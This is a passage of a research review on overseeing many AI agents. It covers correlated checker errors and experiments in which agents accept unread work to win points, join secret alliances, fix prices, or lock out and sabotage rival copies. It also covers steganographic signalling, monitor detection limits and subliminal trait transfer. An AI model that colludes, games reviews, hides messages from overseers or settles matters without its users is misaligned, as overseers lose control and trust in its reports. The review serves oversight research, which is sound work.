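A company could also have several models check the same piece of work. Suppose that each checker gives a score with an error of variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of n scores has an error variance of σ²/n, so each extra checker makes the average more accurate. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The n checkers are then worth only

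n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. When r is 0.2, ten checkers are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of checkers is worth more than 5, because the limit is 1/r.

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their overall agreement doesn't measure how alike their errors are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at questions that two models both got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In a second dataset, with 349 models, it was 42% compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

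Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy and takes account of each model's confidence. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key and found that, after allowing for accuracy, the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One way this can happen, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. An untrusted monitor could pass a copy's faulty experiment for this reason, without colluding.

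Researchers have since used the formula to work out how many independent checkers a group is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two responses was better. One group was five small open models, each used with two prompts, and another was three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping.

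The closest measurement for copies of a single model comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 open models for rough numerical estimates and collected 2.5 million answers.

| Study | Checkers | Error correlation, r | Number of checkers | Worth in independent checkers | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
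| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Copies of one model | 0.906 | 30 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different small models | 0.591 | 30 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Kohli | Models from seven families | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | Models with varied prompts | 0.36 | 21 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small models, two prompts each | 0.206 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

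The rows are only roughly comparable because the tasks and kinds of error differ. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of one model was little more accurate than using one copy, typically reducing the error by 1.7%. When the copies discussed their answers, they disagreed 93% less but kept their shared error. A company that let copies discuss a result until they agreed might become more confident in the same mistake. The models were small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published the same measurement for the models that now do research at AI companies.

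Using a checker from another model family helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In the *SynthAVE* data, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a smaller gap, 0.44 versus 0.39, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but small models make more mistakes. A mixed group of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent checkers, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4, but their vote was right 93.3% of the time. This effective number of checkers measures how much separate information a group provides, but does not predict how often its vote will be right.

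Results are mixed on whether voting helps. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model (90.5%). At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Human reviewers seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models forecasting events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because almost everyone gets a surprising event wrong.

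### When every checker misses

For sabotage, a company mostly cares about the chance that every checker misses the same flaw. If ten checkers each miss it half the time, independently, they all miss it about 0.1% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a formula that combines the independent case with the shared one. With probability r, all the checkers succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent. When r is 0.2, the chance that all ten miss the flaw becomes

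0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 10%

which is about a hundred times higher. The paper itself draws a much more optimistic conclusion from the formula. It claims that eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still fail only 3.4 times in a million. This looks like an error, because with that correlation the formula gives a failure rate of nearly 5%. To meet the target, the correlation would have to be below 0.0001.

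The formula also covers only one way errors can be related. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that groups with the same accuracies and the same correlation between every pair can still differ in how often all their members fail at once. When Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 families, all the models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while calculations from the correlations between pairs had predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect as a shared blind spot. Still, the result suggests that even a correct r can make a group of checkers look safer than it is.

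Kohli found the same thing on a smaller scale. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous sentences that people also disagreed on.

### How independent copies really are

The evidence on whether copies behave independently is mixed, and nearly all of it concerns unintended mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (*The Hot Mess of AI*, 2026) typically ran a model at least 30 times on each question and separated the errors that recurred from those that varied between runs. The share of errors that varied grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Research tasks are long, so this is a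 reason to think copies doing research would be closer to the independent case.

Other results point towards shared errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran models three times on images of tangled coloured paths. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence of eight colours 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

Fortuna and Bertalanič offer a way to reconcile the two. Their copies tended to go wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, but on any given question, each copy's remaining error was independent of the others'. If misbehaviour works similarly, the copies share a reaction to certain situations. Suppose that 1% of projects contain something that tempts the model, and that an instance on such a project misbehaves with probability 0.1, so that the average rate is 0.001, as in the first example. If a thousand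 instances work on a thousand unrelated projects, the chance that at least one misbehaves is 63%. If they all work on the same project, the chance is only 1%, but when it happens, about a hundred of them misbehave. A company can therefore move from one case towards the other by dividing up the work differently, without changing the model.

The high chance that some instance misbehaves and the high chance that some instance reports it both depend on the assumption that instances act independently. A company can't assume independence for one and a shared disposition for the other without a reason, since both tendencies come from the same training. The chance of catching a single act is low because a fixed staff chooses transcripts at random, and the large number of false alarms comes mainly from the rarity of sabotage. How much extra checkers can help depends on how correlated their errors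 are, and the correlation among honest errors is a poor guide to the correlation among copies that deliberately cover for one another. If one flaw in training made the instances misbehave, kept them silent and led their checkers to pass the work, running more of them would improve none of these odds. Human reviewers would then have many bad transcripts to find, but only if they could recognise them.

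## Experiments on collusion between agents

In theory, copies of one model might approve each other's bad work because they share a goal or expect favours in return. In the experiment closest to that situation, agents instead began approving bad work because honest reviewing kept losing them points. Nobody seems to have run a collusion experiment on real safety research, and few researchers have varied the size of the group. Most results concern how collusion starts among a handful of agents doing other work.

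### Reviewers that learn to approve unread work

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which two instances of the same model work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completes a separate task, such as analysing code or extracting records. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log, which records the tool calls behind the answer. A log usually has between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but an agent can send only about 1,000 per episode, so the complete log never arrives and the only way to obey the rule is to reject. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the design and analyses the results.

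The agents earn points for correct verdicts, whether or not the reviewer followed the rule. Because most of the work is correct, an agent that follows the rule repeatedly learns that its verdict was wrong. After each episode, the agent writes a private note on why it earned the points it did, which stays in its memory. After rejecting correct work, one agent wrote that it should interpret the rule "as needing sufficient evidence", and in the next episode it accepted the work it reviewed.

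Luo and colleagues report that no pair of agents colluded in the first episode, but that by the end of 93.6% of the runs, across ten models, the agents had begun to accept each other's work without reading it. Luo and colleagues also calculated how often each model did this on ten of the fifty task sequences.

| Model | Episodes in which both agents accepted unread work | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|
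| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

Each row covers only 100 episodes, so small differences mean little. The two Claude models solved the most tasks but still colluded in about 80% of episodes, while Gemma colluded far less than models of similar ability.

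The private notes were good predictors of what an agent would do next. All 100 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted unread work. Instances that were still rejecting unread work accepted it in the next episode 97.2% of the time after writing such a note, and never after any other kind. An overseer who could read the notes would have had some warning. Because these agents were not hiding anything, the experiment is a poor test of whether people would notice collusion by agents that tried to hide it.

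Luo and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues found less collusion when agents had access to less of their history, but they don't say how much less. This fits Drexler's suggestion of withholding memory, though that remedy works poorly for research agents. Removing the cause later may not be enough to stop collusion. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Cahyono (2026) in which colluding agents kept accepting unverified work after the incentive was gone and they had new partners.

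### Why honest reviewing loses points

Luo and colleagues explain the drift with a short calculation. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth and nothing otherwise. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, an agent that accepts it without reading earns 10p points on average, and one that rejects it earns 10(1 − p). Accepting therefore scores higher whenever p is above one half. The model they studied most closely got about 87% of its tasks right, so accepting its work unread earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it, as the rule requires, earns 1.3.

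A designer might try to fix this by penalising reviewers that accept wrong work. Suppose that a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting wrong work costs a further L. Accepting unread work is then worth p − (1 − p)(1 + L) on average, and rejecting it is worth (1 − p) − p. Accepting still pays more if

L < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.87, the penalty has to be more than about 11 times the reward for a right verdict. At p = 0.95 it has to be more than 36 times the reward, and at p = 0.99 more than 196 times. A penalty that keeps reviewers honest about a mediocre model's work will therefore become too small as the model improves, unless someone keeps raising it. The same problem could arise outside the game if a company rated its reviewing agents by how often later results confirmed their verdicts.

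It is debatable whether this is collusion. In Tirole's model, the supervisor hides evidence in return for something. These reviewers have no evidence to hide, and accepting benefits each of them whatever the other does. A single reviewer facing an honest worker would probably learn the same habit. However, the agents do share some interest, since each also earns points when the other judges its work correctly. One agent wrote that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", which is an exchange of favours. Both agents also break a rule they know, so the result fits the broad definition of collusion as cooperation against the overseers' rules.

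The agents were told to earn as many points as they could while complying with the rule, and nobody told them to collude. But the design pushed them hard toward it, because they had no honest way to score well. A real company would presumably notice that its reviewers could never open the files. Luo and colleagues also ran a version in which the log could be sent, which is a fairer comparison with ordinary work. Even then, Qwen3.6-27B accepted without the complete log in 47.5% of its verdicts. Some of those logs had arrived with only their formatting changed, and the figure is 35% under a more lenient check.

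### Training reviewers on evidence

Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depends on the evidence behind a verdict. When the agent has the complete log, a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even if the work turns out to be correct. Accepting unread work is now penalized however good the other agent is, and an agent that rejects everything misses the reward it could earn by reading the logs that do arrive. The points and feedback inside the game did not change, so the trained agents were under the same pressure as before.

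The share of episodes in which both agents accepted unread work fell from 65.0% to 1.0% on ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues had kept out of training. The agents did their own tasks about as well as before (86.5% correct, compared with 87.0%). The training used only 192 interactions of six episodes each, but its effect lasted for all ten episodes of the test. The effect also held with a reworded rule and with tighter or looser limits on messages.

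The results for mixed pairs are perhaps the most useful, because a company may not be able to retrain every agent. A trained reviewer working with an untrained partner accepted unread work in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained reviewer. The partner's behavior hardly changed, but if both reviewers have to approve the work, the trained reviewer's refusal is enough to block it.

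These tests all used one model, in pairs, in a single environment. The method also needs a rule that a program can check, such as whether a complete log arrived. A program can confirm that a reviewer received the data from a safety experiment, but not that the reviewer thought properly about the data. Even with this simple rule, when the log could be sent, the trained model still accepted without the complete log in 33% of its verdicts, or 21% by the lenient check. The reviewers also had no stake in the work's conclusions. Training them out of a shortcut is weak evidence about a reviewer that is trying to get a false result approved, since it could read the whole log and approve the result anyway.

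### Agents offered a secret ally

The review game had only two agents, so neither had to choose a partner. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would choose one when offered the chance. Four agents played against each other, and one of them received an offer of either a private channel to another player or secret hints to share with one. The offer described the tool as unfair to the other players, and the agent could refuse it. If the agent accepted, it named a partner, and the alliance began only if the partner agreed.

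Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer, but their refusals depended on the wording. When the offer kept the tool private and exclusive but didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were sensitive to wording in the same way. Raising ethical concerns in the offer had the opposite effect, and the larger models then accepted no more than 16% of the time. Someone trying to recruit an agent probably wouldn't describe the plan as unfair, so a test that does may be too easy to pass.

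Many alliances failed to form because Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not join them. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it asked Claude to join it 97% of the time and Claude always refused, so only 3% of its attempts led to an alliance. This modestly supports Anderson's advice to use a different model as a monitor. However, Claude also turned down tools that were fair and open to everyone, so it may have been refusing tools rather than collusion.

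Zeng and Rudzicz used only four small open models to study what happened after an alliance formed. In one of the games, a player lays cards face down and says what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. This resembles review, since a false claim stands unless someone challenges it. After two players got a private channel, they challenged 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%. Nearly three quarters of their 1,869 messages included a promise not to challenge each other, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Nobody had told them to make these promises, whereas the secret hints included an instruction to spare partners.

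The result probably overstates how readily the models would collude at work. Bluffing is part of the game, and the instructions told the agents to maximise their points. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel. Every game had four players, so the experiment did not test whether alliances become harder in larger groups.

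In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as dividing up software jobs or arranging hospital transfers. They gave two agents a private channel, without telling them to misuse it, and compared the outcome with runs in which all the agents used one public channel. They measured how far each agent fell short of the best result it could have achieved. A pair had an advantage if its members fell short by less than the other agents did.

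The pair's advantage grew in 11 of 19 models, which Nakamura and colleagues describe as a propensity to collude. On this count alone, the evidence is weak. If the private channel had made no difference and the advantage was equally likely to grow or not in each model, it would grow in 11 or more about 32% of the time. When the instructions told the pair to put its own reward first, the count was 15 of 19, and a count at least that high would happen by chance about 1% of the time. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that agents can collude when told to, but much weaker evidence that they do so unasked. In one unprompted exchange printed in the paper, two agents simply agree on who will take which job so that they don't duplicate work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a private channel also gives the pair more room to plan, and that they can't separate this from the effect of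 secrecy.

A judge model rated how collusive the agents' messages sounded, and across the 19 models this rating had almost no relation to the advantage that the pair gained. Some agents planned to collude but then often chose harmless actions, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent. An overseer who read only the messages would flag some harmless pairs and miss some harmful ones.

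In the hospital tests, a pair of agents instructed to harm the shared result did so more reliably if it included the agent that controlled everyone's supplies. The equivalent in research might be the instance that maintains a scoring program that every other instance uses. Nakamura and colleagues varied the number of bad agents only in a test of misinformation, where several agents repeated a false claim about a colleague's availability. Belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, but the group's schedule suffered less.

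### Groups that ignore an objection

Agents can also fail to check one another without any arrangement between them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with groups running on the same model, using the same 12 tasks. Ten of the tasks were consulting proposals, each based on a case in which a US regulator had acted against companies for a profitable but harmful practice. The other two were software projects. In the main comparison, no agent was told to behave badly.

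With Claude Opus 4.1, groups of agents served the client better than single agents did, but they followed Anthropic's published rules for the model less closely. In one task described by Shen and colleagues, a bank wanted to make more money from loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers because this would be predatory, and it scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The group proposed loans aimed at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Single agents refused more often, but this explains only about a fifth of the ethics gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also judged the groups' work less ethical.

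Shen and colleagues give two explanations. First, an agent that handles only the financial projections may never consider who gets hurt, because its part of the task doesn't mention them. Second, when one agent did object, the others sometimes ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In a software project, one agent asked another to approve a news recommender that would favour misinformation. The second agent had built a more balanced version, but it approved the worse one without comment.

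This affects the hope that at least one of many instances will report a problem. Having many instances helps less if the others can work around the one that objects, so an instance that objects probably needs a direct way to reach a person.

Shen and colleagues tested 90 groups of 3 to 16 agents and found that neither the size of a group nor the way it was organised had much effect on the scores. The choice of model mattered more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between groups and single agents almost disappeared for the consulting tasks, falling from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. It also nearly disappeared in a task about treating hospital patients, but remained at 0.14 in the news project. The two GPT models showed little gap, although one behaved poorly even on its own and the other struggled to work in a group. Better training can evidently help, but a developer that tests only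 single agents can't tell which group tasks the gap has closed on.

Groups can fail to use an honest member's information even without any ethical conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. For most models, groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. An instance that notices a problem with an experiment may have the same difficulty persuading the others.

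### Copies as partners and as rivals

Anthropic also tested how well larger groups of agents work together, since this limits how well they could collude. In one test, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, and agents working independently found 21 while generating 6.5 million. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token within the core code of each project. The group found about three times as many flaws per token overall, but about half of its finds were outside that code, and the independent agents had been confined to it. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so working as a group seems to have changed which flaws the agents found more than how efficiently they found them.

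Finding flaws is easy to divide up, but Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, where one agent's changes can break another's. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that made it into the finished code fell steeply as the group grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. This is some of the only evidence on how coordination changes with group size, and it suggests that until recently a plan with dozens of interdependent parts would probably have failed. However, the experiment measured legitimate teamwork, and a conspiracy might need far less coordination.

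The same agents often matched one another without trying to. When 30 of them started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Two of the 30 agents picked at random would both have chosen that name about 35% of the time. That is remarkably high given that any name would have worked, but well below the 90% confidence needed in the earlier example of two copies colluding.

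In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed each other at the same time, even though they could communicate. Thinking alike did not lead them to cooperate either, although a player that expects its copy to make the same choice might have a reason to.

Anthropic tested collusion in a pricing game where three to eight AI agents acted as competing sellers, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the standard cartel model, collusion is harder to sustain among more sellers, with eight firms needing a discount factor of at least 0.875 compared with 0.67 for three, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the larger groups colluded less. It reports that agents without a channel still colluded by matching one another's published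 prices to the penny. This evidence is ambiguous, because fierce competition can also drive every seller to the same price.

In another experiment, Anthropic had three instances of the same model rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first about the others. With every model tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to undo the others' work, lock them out and disguise what they were doing. Anthropic had not told them to fight, but it had given them goals that could not all be met. This supports the theoretical point that identical instances can be rivals when each pursues its own task.

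The outcome depended on the model. Over 120 runs each, most conflicts between instances of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, while 98% of those between instances of Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they agreed among themselves to hold a contest, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. A peaceful settlement can therefore be a small act of collusion if the agents make it without asking the people they work for.

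### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) directly tested Anderson's concern that a harmful goal might spread through a group. They had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread. The beliefs ranged from fairly harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales, to dangerous ones, such as the idea that AI should dominate people. The seeded agent spread its belief deliberately, following instructions that an automated search had refined until they worked well, but the other five agents began with ordinary instructions.

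The harmless beliefs spread in nearly every model tested. Belief in AI supremacy spread among instances of Gemini 3 Flash and two open models, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Where a dangerous belief spread, agents often discussed converting or excluding those that had not adopted it. Some of these discussions were between agents that had both started out normal, so the collusion had spread beyond the agent that Papadopoulos and colleagues had planted. Seriously harmful actions were rare.

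To imitate a larger network, Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed beliefs along chains of up to ten agents, clearing each agent's conversation between meetings. Many beliefs changed or faded as agents restated them, though a few survived the whole chain. Agents with a task to do passed on beliefs less, mostly because they got distracted. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all transmission, and some of the warned agents talked the others out of the belief. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited at present. They say an agent with such a belief could in principle undermine safety research, but they didn't test this. The coding group also always had six members.

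Behaviour might also get worse without anyone planting a belief. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that models playing repeated three-player games drifted towards antisocial behaviour just by interacting. The games rewarded exploiting the other players, so these agents, like the reviewers of unread work, had an incentive to behave badly. Repeating the original instructions often made the drift worse. General reminders to follow the rules may do little against pressure from the situation itself, even if warnings work well against threats that designers can describe in advance.

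## Evidence on hidden signals between agents

The reviewers' private notes and the card players' promises were in plain words, so an overseer with enough time could have read them. If agents hid their messages inside innocent-looking text, overseers would need another way to detect the messages.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated the problem with a story about two prisoners planning an escape. The warden lets them write to each other, but he reads every letter and will stop them if anything looks suspicious. A letter in code would give them away, so they have to hide the plan in letters that read like ordinary news.

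Before the warden starts reading, the prisoners must agree on how the recipient will find the hidden plan. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) points out that a message can stay hidden without a secret key, as long as the hidden content already looks like random noise.

Two strangers have no shared convention for hidden signals, and the warden may notice if they try to agree on one by letter. Copies of a model, however, have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they associate words in the same way, and each can estimate what a copy would read into a sentence. They might even arrive at the same convention separately, much as many of Anthropic's agents chose the same branch name.

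The company also has an advantage because it owns the model and can show a suspicious message to another copy and ask that copy to interpret it. This helps only if the copy answers honestly. A private agreement between two instances would be harder to uncover this way than a convention that any copy could work out.

### How well any test of the messages could do

In 1998, Christian Cachin treated the warden's task as a statistical test, as *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) explains. The warden has to decide whether a letter comes from the distribution of ordinary letters or from the distribution of letters with hidden content. Relative entropy, D, measures how different the two distributions are, and it is zero if they are identical. Suppose that the warden reads n independent letters and never accuses innocent prisoners. The probability β that he misses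 a hidden correspondence is then

β ≥ e^(−nD)

Let D be the relative entropy between ordinary letters and letters with hidden messages. If D is 0.01, a warden who allows no false alarms misses at least 99% of hidden messages when he has only one letter to judge from. If he accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, he can still catch only about 3%. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) notes that relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so the minimum miss rate with no false alarms falls to 37% after 100 letters and below 1% after 500. If D is exactly zero, which Cachin called perfect security, no number of letters will help him detect hidden messages.

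The formula describes the best possible test, and a real warden would probably do worse because he doesn't know either distribution exactly. It also applies only to what the warden can learn from the letters. A company can also look inside its models, so it may detect a signal that is undetectable in the text.

### Looking for collusion inside the models

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of collusion in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to steer the committee's vote. The probe scores how much each agent resembles a colluder. The researchers tried five ways of judging the whole group, including taking the highest score and measuring how similar the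 agents' activations are.

They then tested the probes on a blackjack game without retraining them. One agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to signal when its partner should raise its bets, while two honest agents played alongside. The partners agreed on a new code in a private channel before each game. Another test used six unfamiliar kinds of scenario, such as code reviews where one reviewer ignores a planted flaw. In the scenario closest to safety research, agents slant a research recommendation. The table gives the AUROC of whichever method did best.

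| Model | Committees | Blackjack | All unfamiliar scenarios | Slanted research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The blackjack result is impressive because reading the conversation to detect collusion hardly worked. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game when told to look for suspicious behaviour. Even with examples of collusion to learn from, a Claude Sonnet model caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

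The table makes the methods look better than they would in practice, because it shows the best score on each test and the best method varied from test to test. On GPT-OSS's blackjack games, one method scored 0.99 and another 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A company would have to choose a method before it knew which one worked. The slanted-research scores are also less reliable because they come from at most 12 runs per model.

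In the unfamiliar scenarios with Llama, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate. This is a rough estimate because there were only 36 honest runs to measure false alarms on. Group size also seemed to affect detection. When Rose and colleagues doubled the group to eight Qwen agents, the best AUROC in unfamiliar scenarios fell from 0.88 to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded. Detection in blackjack stayed almost perfect.

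The method requires the activations of every agent involved. A company has these for its own models, and anyone can get them for an open model, but a customer who uses another company's model over the internet can't. This makes it harder to follow Anderson's advice to choose a monitor from a different family, because a company can't read the activations of a rival's closed model.

### Detecting the instruction or the decision

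Every colluder in these tests had secret instructions to collude, and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by giving some agents the same instructions plus a note that they had decided to refuse. Their version of Rose and colleagues' probe could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A new probe trained on data that included refusers separated the two perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the text and rescored the same replies. Some of that drop may be because the shortened text was unlike anything in the probe's training data.

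The blackjack colluders had secret instructions, as did the colluders in Mohsin and Rahman's committee votes and code reviews. The near-perfect scores may therefore be weak evidence on whether probes can detect hidden signals themselves.

A probe may still detect the decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 in the test with the instructions removed. When used to monitor whole committees with the instructions left in, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

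They also trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights instead of stating it in instructions, and their probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. This is the closest experiment to a model with a hidden aim, and the most encouraging result for overseers. However, the colluders were trained differently from the honest agents, so the probes may have detected some other effect of that training.

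Probes did much worse on collusion that nobody had planted. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on 480 rounds of the reviewing game that Shi and colleagues designed. In 229 of those rounds, an agent had accepted work without reading it. The best of the five probe methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than chance. A model that read the agents' explanations found openly collusive reasoning in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

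### Traits that pass without a message

Models can also influence each other through innocent-looking data without any attempt to communicate. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats too, although the data never mentions them.

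The effect extends beyond favourite animals to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered general instructions, and a student model trained on the answers got better at counting letters. The largest improvement was 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8% accuracy. A control student trained on the ordinary model's answers didn't improve.

One explanation is that the teacher's instruction pushes its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes everything it writes. A student that learns to imitate the writing shifts in the same direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that traits researchers couldn't produce by pushing a model's activity directly, such as a love of raccoons, didn't pass to students either, which supports this explanation. Part of the direction is specific to each model, which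 would explain why traits pass less easily between different models.

Researchers disagree about how closely related two models must be for a trait to pass between them. Cloud and colleagues thought the models must share a base model, the version before the final stages of training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that both models must start training from the same initial weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a preference for bears passed from one model to a different one in 26 of 30 pairs, including some pairs whose models had different designs. In *Beyond Owls*, however, nothing passed from a Qwen model to one from Nvidia's Nemotron family. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) seems right to conclude that the effect is strongest with a shared base model but that there is decent evidence of weaker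 transfer without one.

The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves memory and compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, the effect might matter less for a company that retrains all of a model's weights.

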